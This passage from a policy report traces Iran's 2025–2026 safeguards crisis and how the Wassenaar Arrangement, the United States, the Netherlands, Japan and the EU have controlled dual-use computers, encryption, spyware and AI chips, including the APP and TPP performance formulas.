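An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, the two repairs that the Iraqi case had prompted.

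On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution against the country. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

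The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the first attacks began. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has made such material. The stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6). The agency uses 25 kilograms as the rough amount needed for one bomb, so this would be enough for about ten.

Weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90% uranium-235, but uranium enriched to 60% is much closer to weapons grade than it sounds. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 60% while keeping all 7 means removing about 988 of the other atoms. Reaching 90% then means removing roughly 4 more.

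The inspectors do not know where this material is, though they counted it regularly before the war. Since then they have seen vehicles come and go in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of it, but they have not been allowed inside. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agency does not know the new plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

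The two sides blame each other for the loss of access. Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable" while it remained under threat of attack. The IAEA replied that nothing allows a party to suspend its safeguards agreement, and its director general has also condemned attacks on nuclear plants. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be operating. This probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb from scratch, but the bombing also ended most of the monitoring that would have shown whether Iran was trying to make one.

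Other governments may also notice that Iran was still in the treaty when two nuclear-armed states bombed it, whereas nobody has bombed North Korea since it left. Iranian politicians have certainly noticed, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense argument in Tehran. On 23 November the head of a parliamentary committee said that several bills to leave the treaty were ready and awaited a decision from the leadership, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026). If Iran gives notice, the other members will have three months to respond, and they agree no more on a penalty for leaving than they did in 2003.

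## How the Wassenaar Arrangement works and how it handled software, 1996 to 2021

The founders of the Wassenaar Arrangement gave up CoCom's veto over individual sales but kept a veto over changes to the control lists. This suited measurable goods such as computers. It worked less well for software, which caused the members serious trouble twice before anyone tried to list AI.

### A shared list and separate decisions

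CoCom's members provisionally called its replacement the "New Forum". Six other countries that had cooperated with CoCom joined the talks by March 1994, and Russia and four Central European states followed in September 1995. That December, the governments agreed to establish the new arrangement at a meeting in Wassenaar, a Dutch town near The Hague. Their first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off before they had agreed on every point. It resumed in July with 33 founding members, and the new control lists took effect on 1 November.

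The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the Initial Elements, is in its *Basic Documents* (2015). The stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, and the text rules out directing the Arrangement against any state or group of states. Unlike CoCom's members, Wassenaar's have never agreed on whom to keep the goods from. India, the latest of the 42 members, joined in 2017. Members consider whether an applicant makes arms or industrial equipment, runs effective export controls and follows the other supplier groups' rules. Any member can block an application.

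Each government decides alone whether to license an export. The members promise only to require licenses for the items on the lists and to tell one another about some of the results. Russia and Ukraine qualify even this promise in a footnote to the Initial Elements, where they treat the Munitions List as a reference for choosing which dual-use goods to control.

Suppose Japan refuses to license a sonar system for a company in a non-member state. If the sonar is on the Sensitive List, a stricter part of the dual-use list, Japan should inform the other members within 60 days and name the buyer. Germany may still sell the same system to the same company, but it has to report the sale within 60 days if Japan's refusal is less than three years old. Under CoCom, Japan could have blocked a German sale to a communist state. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Germany would be expected to consult Japan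 first.

The rules are looser for ordinary items on the dual-use list. Japan would report its refusals only twice a year, as totals for each country, so Germany might never learn which company Japan distrusted. The reporting rules also apply only to exports to non-members, so a government that blocks a sale to a buyer in Russia, which is a member, does not have to report it.

Members keep these reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often one member sells what another has refused to sell. Casey notes that some members of the US Congress soon doubted whether the Arrangement could coordinate controls aimed at particular countries, which it was not really designed to do.

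The lists have probably mattered more than the reports. CSIS points out that many countries, including some non-members, base their export control laws on the lists. Hong Kong, for example, has copied the entry for computers into its own law and amended it repeatedly to keep up, as its Trade and Industry Department's control list shows.

### From a proposal to national law

Any member can propose a change to the lists. Technical experts from the member governments examine the proposals during the year, and the plenary, normally in December, adopts those that no member opposes. Under the agreed criteria, a dual-use item should be a major element in developing or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether non-members sell it, whether governments can specify it clearly and objectively and control its export effectively, and whether another supplier group already covers it.

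Most of the resulting changes are small and technical. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the members updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that they no longer thought had any military significance.

The formula for rating computers shows how a proposal becomes national law. From 1991 governments rated computers by composite theoretical performance. By the early 2000s this measure greatly overrated machines built from ordinary processors, and calculating it sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design data. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) describes how an American advisory committee of company and government experts devised a replacement. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, and the other members accepted it unanimously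 that December. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) made it American law on 24 April 2006.

That took about four months, which is fast. The members agreed in December 2021 to raise the limit for computers, but BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) applied the change to American exporters only from 14 March 2023. The European Union has had similar delays. The control list it adopted in September 2025 and published that November incorporated Wassenaar's lists of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). It adopted the 2025 decisions in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). During these gaps, an exporter in one member state can need a licence for something that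 a competitor in another can ship freely.

### What the computer formula measures

Adjusted peak performance (APP) is a weighted sum over all the processors in a computer:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

*R* is the peak number of additions and multiplications, in trillions, that a processor can perform each second on 64-bit numbers. *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor has instructions that act on a whole row of numbers at once, and the definition sets a minimum size for its hardware. Vector processors get the higher weight because they come closer to their peak speed on real problems. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT).

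Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Its weight is 0.9 if it counts as a vector processor and 0.3 if it does not, and the classification is open to argument. A single chip scores 0.3 × 67 = 20.1 WT or 0.9 × 67 = 60.3 WT, and a server with eight of them scores 160.8 or 482.4 WT. With either weight, the server exceeds the current limit of 70 WT and a single chip does not.

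In 2006 the limit was 0.75 WT. One of the largest machines in BIS's guide, a Cray supercomputer with 1,024 vector processors, scored 16.6 WT, less than a single H100 scores at the lower weight. The members have raised the limit about 93-fold since 2006, for the same reason that CoCom kept raising its own.

A more serious problem for AI is that the formula counts only 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits. That precision matters when simulating a nuclear explosion or the airflow around a missile, because small errors can accumulate over millions of steps. Rounding errors mostly do little harm in AI training, which consists of a very large number of small, approximate adjustments. AI developers therefore use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which hold only two or three digits but let a chip work much faster. Lockwood reports in *peak FLOPS* that the H100 can perform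 about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost 15 times its 64-bit rate.

Chip designers have since cut back on 64-bit hardware because AI customers have little use for it. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is more than twice as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but can perform only a little over one trillion 64-bit operations a second.

| System | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 64-bit operations per second (trillions) | APP at weight 0.3 | APP at weight 0.9 | Above 70 WT? |
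|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 989 | 67 | 20.1 | 60.3 | No |
| Server with eight H100s | 7,900 | 536 | 160.8 | 482.4 | Yes |
| Server with eight B300s | about 18,000 | about 10 | about 3 | about 9 | No |

By this measure, the more powerful AI server is less sensitive. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero, however quickly it trained models.

The formula also leaves out most of the size of an AI data centre, because it adds up only processors that share memory or use a specially designed connection. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* gives a system of four linked H100s as an example of what the rule covers. But under BIS's guide, the formula does not add up servers joined by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, so a thousand H100 servers on such a network would have the same APP as one. That made sense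 in 2006, when anyone could build a cluster from cheap parts, but companies now train their largest models on clusters of this kind.

The formula was a reasonable way to single out the scientific supercomputers of its day. It is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors. In 2022, the United States introduced a separate measure for AI chips, total processing performance (TPP), which also counts low-precision arithmetic.

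### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep strong encryption from foreign governments and criminals, while banks and online shops needed it to protect their customers. In the mid-1990s the United States generally let companies export only weak encryption. Netscape, for example, offered its web browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad.

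Key length gave Wassenaar's members a number to put in a list. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In December 1998 the members settled on these limits:

| Type of product | Free of control up to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption, with one shared secret key | 56 bits |
| Mass-market products with one shared secret key | 64 bits |
| Public-key encryption based on factoring large numbers | 512 bits |
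| Public-key encryption based on elliptic curves | 112 bits |

The limit for factoring is so much higher because an attacker can factor a number far faster than by trying every possible key.

Well-funded governments could already break much of the encryption that these limits released from control. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine would have needed roughly nine days to try all 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) keys. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possible values, so finding one would have taken up to six and a half years with one machine, or about 24 days with 100. In August 1999 researchers also factored a 512-bit number of the kind used in public-key encryption.

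The members had exempted two kinds of software from control. Mass-market software, which shops sold to anyone and buyers could install without much help, was exempt up to a key length of 64 bits. Public-domain software, which had been released without restrictions on copying, was exempt at any key length. A program with a 128-bit key could therefore need a licence if a company sold it, but not if it was in the public domain.

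Members could set stricter controls than the common list required, and the United States did. Its rules restricted encryption code in electronic form, even if it was already published, but not in print. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exploited this by publishing its source code as a book, shipping the book to Europe and scanning it back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption program. CSIS notes that the Bernstein cases brought source code within the First Amendment's protection of free speech. However, the appeals court later withdrew its 1999 decision for a rehearing that never took place.

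Foreign competition also undermined the controls. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the American government let companies export retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a technical review. Wassenaar dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products that December. The 56-bit limit is still on the list, but exemptions now cover nearly all the encryption in phones and web browsers. Stronger encryption probably made internet commerce much safer, but it also made intelligence agencies' work harder, by an amount that nobody outside them can measure.

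### Spyware and the people who look for flaws

Spyware has no measure comparable to encryption's key length, so when Wassenaar's members tried to control it in 2013, they had to describe it by what it does. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) traces this effort to the Arab Spring, after which it emerged that Western companies such as Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team had supplied surveillance tools to abusive governments. Human rights groups campaigned for export controls, and the members added two entries to the control list, one for systems that monitor internet traffic on a large scale and one for items related to "intrusion software". The monitoring entry caused little argument.

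The members defined intrusion software as software that can evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that takes data, changes data or makes the device follow outside instructions. They controlled the equipment and software for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. If they had controlled that too, someone who crossed a border with an infected phone might have needed a licence.

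Security researchers objected that this described much of their work. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code, with an explanation, to the program's maker, who may be in another country. The explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test clients' networks by breaking into them, with permission, also use tools much like an attacker's. A researcher and a spyware company can have the same code but give it to different people for different reasons.

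The European Union adopted the entries fairly quickly. In the United States, BIS published a draft rule in May 2015 that would have denied export licences by default for products that could exploit flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Google warned that it might have to request thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, because of Japan's version of the controls, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo hacking contest that awards money for demonstrating new flaws. BIS had abandoned its draft by then.

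Correcting the entry took longer than writing it because the correction also needed every member's consent. The United States asked the other members to revise the entry, and they agreed to changes in 2016 and 2017. The revised text exempts information shared to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyberattack. The United States adopted the amended controls in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

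According to Korzak, the 2013 entries were the first international effort to regulate commercial spyware directly, and they brought human rights into an arrangement built around military risks. The entries also influenced the EU's 2021 export control law, which gives human rights more weight. Some evidence of enforcement comes from Germany, where prosecutors in 2023 charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, a successor to part of Gamma's business, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

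The entries did much less to limit the trade as a whole. They cover only a small part of the spyware market, and each government applies them in its own way. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence for dozens of countries and withdrew it only in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, is not a member, and its rules on intrusion software are looser than those Wassenaar adopted in 2013. Korzak notes that a company can also avoid a strict government by moving its offices.

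In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by journalists, reported that several EU governments had used NSO's Pegasus spyware. A European Parliament committee later found that some of this use broke EU law. European export controls could not have stopped it, because the buyers were importing the software. Nobody knows how many harmful sales the controls prevented, and Korzak calls for governments to collect and publish data on applications, approvals and refusals.

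The American critics were right about the original wording, but the campaign against it also delayed American controls on the spyware companies, even though hardly anyone had set out to defend those companies. The members should have foreseen that the 2013 text would cause trouble, because their own criteria for listing an item include whether it can be clearly specified and whether its export can be effectively controlled.

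### The American search for emerging technologies

In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the president permanent authority over dual-use exports. The act also required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security but not yet on any control list. Before controlling a technology, officials had to consider whether other countries were developing it, whether a control would slow its spread, and how much the control would harm American research. The government had to propose any new control to the relevant supplier group. If the group had not adopted it within three years, officials could reconsider keeping the American control.

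That November, BIS asked the public how to identify emerging technologies. Its notice listed 14 broad fields, including biotechnology, quantum computing and AI. Under AI it gave 11 examples, such as neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition and AI chips. BIS did not propose to control all of this, but many companies and universities worried that it might. Students from many countries learn about neural networks in ordinary university courses, and researchers publish most of the methods. A control on the whole field would have failed most of the tests Congress had set.

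The first control on AI software, in January 2020, was extremely narrow. It covered programs specially designed to train a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar geographic data. A program also needed all four of these features:

- a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of the object, such as a type of vehicle
- a function that adjusts the examples for differences in size, colour and rotation
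- a function that trains the network on the examples
- a function that uses the trained network to find the object in new images

American companies needed a licence to export such a program anywhere except Canada. The military concern was reasonable, since software that can count vehicles in satellite images can also help pick targets. But a developer could probably avoid the control by putting the marking tool and the training code in separate products. BIS also seems to have learned from the dispute over intrusion software, since it controlled one named application rather than the general methods.

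The United States proposed the control to Wassenaar, but the pandemic disrupted the group's meetings in 2020. BIS used a temporary procedure that kept the control in force for a year at a time, and extended the control in January 2021 while still seeking agreement. The Wassenaar software controls that CSIS describes do not include this software.

The search had more success with software for designing chips. In December 2021, Wassenaar's members agreed to control programs specially designed for circuits with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side, which helps manufacturers make transistors smaller. The software has few suppliers, and an engineer can check whether a program is made for such circuits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*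 describes the American rule that followed in August 2022, which also covered two semiconductor materials and an engine technology. CSIS finds it unclear why Russia, which could have blocked the decision, allowed it two months before invading Ukraine.

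## Chip controls outside the Wassenaar consensus, 2022 to 2026

Ten months after Wassenaar's members agreed to control software for designing chips, the United States imposed much broader chip controls without asking them. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime and could veto any addition to Wassenaar's control lists. The United States also wanted controls aimed at China, but Wassenaar's founding text rules out directing the Arrangement against any state.

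### The American rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The stated aim was to keep China from using such chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and carry out mass surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The rules fit this broader goal better, because they applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military.

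A chip needed a licence if its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A separate rule covered less powerful chips and other parts if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second within about 1,200 cubic metres.

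The rules for chipmaking machines depended mostly on what the Chinese plant produced. American suppliers needed a licence to equip a plant that made processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, working memory with features of 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a plant, even if all its equipment was foreign. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

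The foreign direct product rule extended the chip controls to factories abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses American machines, so it needs an American licence to send China a chip that exceeds the limits, even if a Chinese company designed it. TSMC reportedly stopped making chips for Biren, a Chinese designer, within weeks.

The 2022 American rules did not restrict most foreign chipmaking machines as they did American ones. ASML and its Japanese counterparts could still sell China much of what American firms could not, so Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict those sales.

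### Calculating total processing performance

BIS adopted the name TPP for this product of speed and bit length in 2023. The full formula is

TPP = 2 × *M* × *L*

where *M* is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second, and *L* is their bit length. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high that relies on skipping zeros, but the formula ignores this.

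Nvidia's A100, from 2020, can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. That is 4% above the limit of 4,800, which BIS evidently chose with this chip in mind. The H100's TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the rules changed in 2023, has a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, just under half the limit.

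| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until a separate order in April 2025 |

### Chips built to fit under the limit

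The A800 and H800 show the weakness of the 2022 rule. The rule restricted a chip only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep its full computing speed and slow only the link. Nvidia introduced the A800 within about a month of the rule and the H800 in 2023. A customer who ran a model on a single chip lost no speed. Training a large model was harder, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but engineers could partly work around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

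In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and let the buyer connect them. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its performance density was at least 5.92. A chip the size of an H100 with a TPP of 4,800 has about that density.

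BIS set looser rules for a middle group of chips, including those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), so it falls just below the TPP threshold of the first definition and the density threshold of the second. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her successors did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

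The revision still left Chinese buyers with much less computing power per chip, since the H800 has the same TPP as the H100 and the H20 has only 15% of it. But TPP does not measure memory speed, which often limits how fast a trained model can produce text. The H20's memory is faster than the original H100's, so the H20 is much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from getting the chips through third countries or foreign subsidiaries.

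### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

American toolmakers complained in 2022 that foreign competitors could take the customers they had lost. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published it. The Dutch and Japanese governments each wrote their own rules.

ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, were already on Wassenaar's list, and the Dutch government had not licensed any for China. From 1 September 2023, the new Dutch rule also controlled the better immersion machines, which shine ultraviolet light of a longer wavelength through a layer of water. A factory can use them to make quite advanced chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, provided the exposures line up. The rule therefore covered machines with an alignment error of 1.5 nanometres or less, which included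 ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. It also covered some equipment for depositing thin layers of material.

Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment, used for cleaning, depositing, heating, printing, etching and inspecting. It applied to all destinations, with easier procedures for 42 that did not include China. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rule, which kept the controls closer to Wassenaar's principles on paper.

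The Netherlands and Japan joined partly because of security concerns. Dutch ministers told parliament that they wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons and preserve the country's technological lead, and Japan has military worries about China. The United States also had considerable leverage. ASML buys the light sources for its machines from its subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington could have extended US law to cover the machines if the Dutch had refused.

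In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended American export controls to some older foreign-made immersion lithography machines. A foreign product normally falls under American law only if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. BIS cut that share to zero for machines with an alignment error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese chip factories and the exporting country did not control them. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for these machines, so it again decided whether they could be exported from the Netherlands.

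Chinese factories had time to prepare before the rules tightened. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Many of the machines were legal purchases for making ordinary chips, but some of the rise was probably stockpiling. China also retaliated three days after the Dutch published their rule by announcing licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use and whose supply China dominates.

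### Wassenaar after the invasion of Ukraine

Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports, citing the EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič, that Russia has used its veto to block Wassenaar updates since 2022. Wassenaar's members keep their negotiations confidential, so outsiders have no full record of what Russia vetoed. The best guide is the extra items that the EU later adopted on its own, which include quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking equipment and certain advanced computing chips.

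Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) says more cautiously that the members had not unanimously agreed to control these items, which leaves open whether governments besides Russia objected. Russia had an obvious motive to object, since Western governments had cut off its supply of chips and any addition to the common list would have helped them coordinate.

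The members nevertheless kept meeting and changing the lists. In 2022, at their first plenary since 2019, they added controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated those on high-performance computers (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes*, 2022). In 2023 they even agreed on controls for equipment used to produce certain electronic components (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes*, 2023). In 2024 they added controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology to make metal powders for 3D printing, and clarified an entry on materials for making chips (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes*, 2024).

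The chair's statement for 2025 mentions updates, clarifications and removals but, unlike the previous three, no new controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement scheduled its next plenary for December 2026 in Vienna, with South Korea in the chair, and had announced no outcome by 5 December. The group can evidently still maintain a useful list of thousands of technical parameters, but it has not been able to add the technologies its Western members care about most.

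Even without a hostile member, Wassenaar would be slow for AI. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* estimates that adding a new technology to the control lists can take up to three years, while Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100 in about two.

### Matching national lists

From 2024, many Wassenaar members adopted similar controls on their own. France began in February with controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors, and Britain followed in March. Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway had tightened their rules by early October, according to CSIS. Japan said it wanted to "supplement" Wassenaar, while Norway pointed out that such controls work only if many countries adopt the same ones.

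National lists fit the EU poorly because goods move freely between member states. If France controls a component and another member does not, a company can move it there and export it. EU law partly addresses this by letting one member require a licence for items on another's national list. The European Commission publishes the lists for this purpose. A compilation described in Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) included graphics processors and other AI chips on Finland's list and chipmaking equipment on the Dutch one. But each government decides whether to act on other members' entries, and exporters have to follow all the lists. CSIS reports complaints from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU that small companies struggle with conflicting national rules.

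The United States gave other governments a reason to match its controls. On 6 September 2024 BIS required licences for a range of quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing technologies, and created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. For example, if BIS lists Australia but not Brazil as having an equivalent control on a cooling system for quantum computers, an American company can ship the system to a laboratory in Australia without applying for a licence, but has to apply to ship it to one in Brazil.

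CSIS counted 11 countries that had adopted or announced such controls, nine of them in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The exception applied to 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each one. A country could join without a treaty or a vote, and Russia had no say. But the United States alone decided which foreign controls were equivalent, and the benefit was mostly relief from a restriction it had just introduced. The 24 technologies did not include AI chips, and the United States has continued to decide by itself which countries may buy them.

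### The EU's 500 series

The Commission wanted a common European list instead of separate national ones. It can amend the EU list without new legislation, but only within limits, because the list is meant to reflect what member states have accepted in the international supplier groups. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* traces the solution to a Commission white paper of January 2024, which suggested using this power to amend the list for items that most members of a group supported but a few had blocked.

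The legal argument depends on what counts as a commitment. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) refers to commitments by member states, "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items uniformly. On this reading, a government can take on a commitment as a Wassenaar member without agreement from Wassenaar as a whole. That is a generous reading, since the Arrangement decides by consensus. But neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, used its right to object, and every EU state except Cyprus is a Wassenaar member.

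The first update of this kind took effect on 15 November 2025. The EU numbers each entry by its origin, so Wassenaar items have numbers below 100 and items from the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, have numbers in the 300s. The new entries start at 500. For example, 2B352 covers equipment that the Australia Group agreed to control, and 4A506 covers quantum computers. An exporter can therefore tell from the number alone that no supplier group agreed to the control. Member states are expected to drop national entries that overlap with the new ones, and the Netherlands had begun to do so by 24 November.

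Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* describes the 500 series as EU-only controls, but they closely resemble American and British ones. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced a further update to Britain's controls, tightening those on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. It attributes the change to Britain's wider international commitments. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November 2026 and expected them to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

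### Which computing chips the EU controls

The EU's additional controls on chips are in entry 3A501. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) identifies two additions from 2025, one for chips that work at the extremely low temperatures of many quantum computers and one headed "Integrated circuits". According to Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025), the 2025 controls on high-performance chips cover devices such as field-programmable logic devices, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after purchase. Engineers use these devices in radar, telecommunications and some AI systems, but companies do not usually train large models on them.

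Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, which the Commission adopted on 14 September 2026, broadened the entry. It took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The Brussels Times reported that the new items include some advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, among them chips with "one or more digital processing units". The American entry for AI chips describes them in almost the same words, so the EU very likely meant to cover the same kind of product.

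That description alone would cover almost every processor, including the one in a phone. Only the limits on TPP and performance density make the American entry specific. Neither AEB nor The Brussels Times gives the European limits, so their summaries do not show whether an H100 or an H20 needs an EU licence. To find out, an exporter has to compare the chip with the parameters in 3A501.

The regulation also covers more chipmaking equipment, including tools for extreme ultraviolet lithography, for cleaning single wafers, and for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium. These entries may matter more than those for chips, because European companies are essential suppliers of the equipment but make few leading AI chips. A European chip control would mainly affect resale, such as a data-centre operator in Germany selling used Nvidia servers to a buyer in Asia. American law already requires a licence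 for many such sales, but a European entry lets European customs officers enforce the requirement under their own law.

### Wassenaar minus one or a new CoCom

"Wassenaar minus one" is the idea that the other 41 members should carry on without Russia. They cannot expel it, because Wassenaar has no procedure for doing so and any decision would need Russia's vote. CSIS adds that an attempt to exclude Russia might drive out other members as well.

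The members could instead adopt whatever 41 of them support, and leave the official list in force as it is. The EU has already done much of this with the 500 series. According to CSIS, VDMA, the association of German machine builders, asked governments to carry out proposals that Russia might veto. This approach adds controls quickly. Its main weakness is that members would have similar lists but no common policy on licences. The Netherlands and Japan could control the same machine and still disagree about which Chinese factories may buy it.

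A new CoCom could set such a policy. In his case for a new regime, published after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Wolf argues that the existing supplier groups were never designed for strategic competition with particular countries. A regime for advanced chips would need only a few governments, because nearly all the important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. It could include Taiwan, which is not a member of Wassenaar, and a committee of six could meet every week, as CoCom did.

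Replacing Wassenaar altogether would lose much of its reach. CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the non-members that follow its lists. György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, told a conference in August 2026 that Wassenaar holds regular talks with 45 non-members and called its lists "a public good" (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). A group of American allies would probably find it harder to persuade India or Malaysia to copy its rules. Those countries make few advanced chips, but smugglers can send chips through them. CSIS puts nearly 150 countries in a "grey zone" with weak oversight and finds fewer than 40 willing to enforce strict controls.

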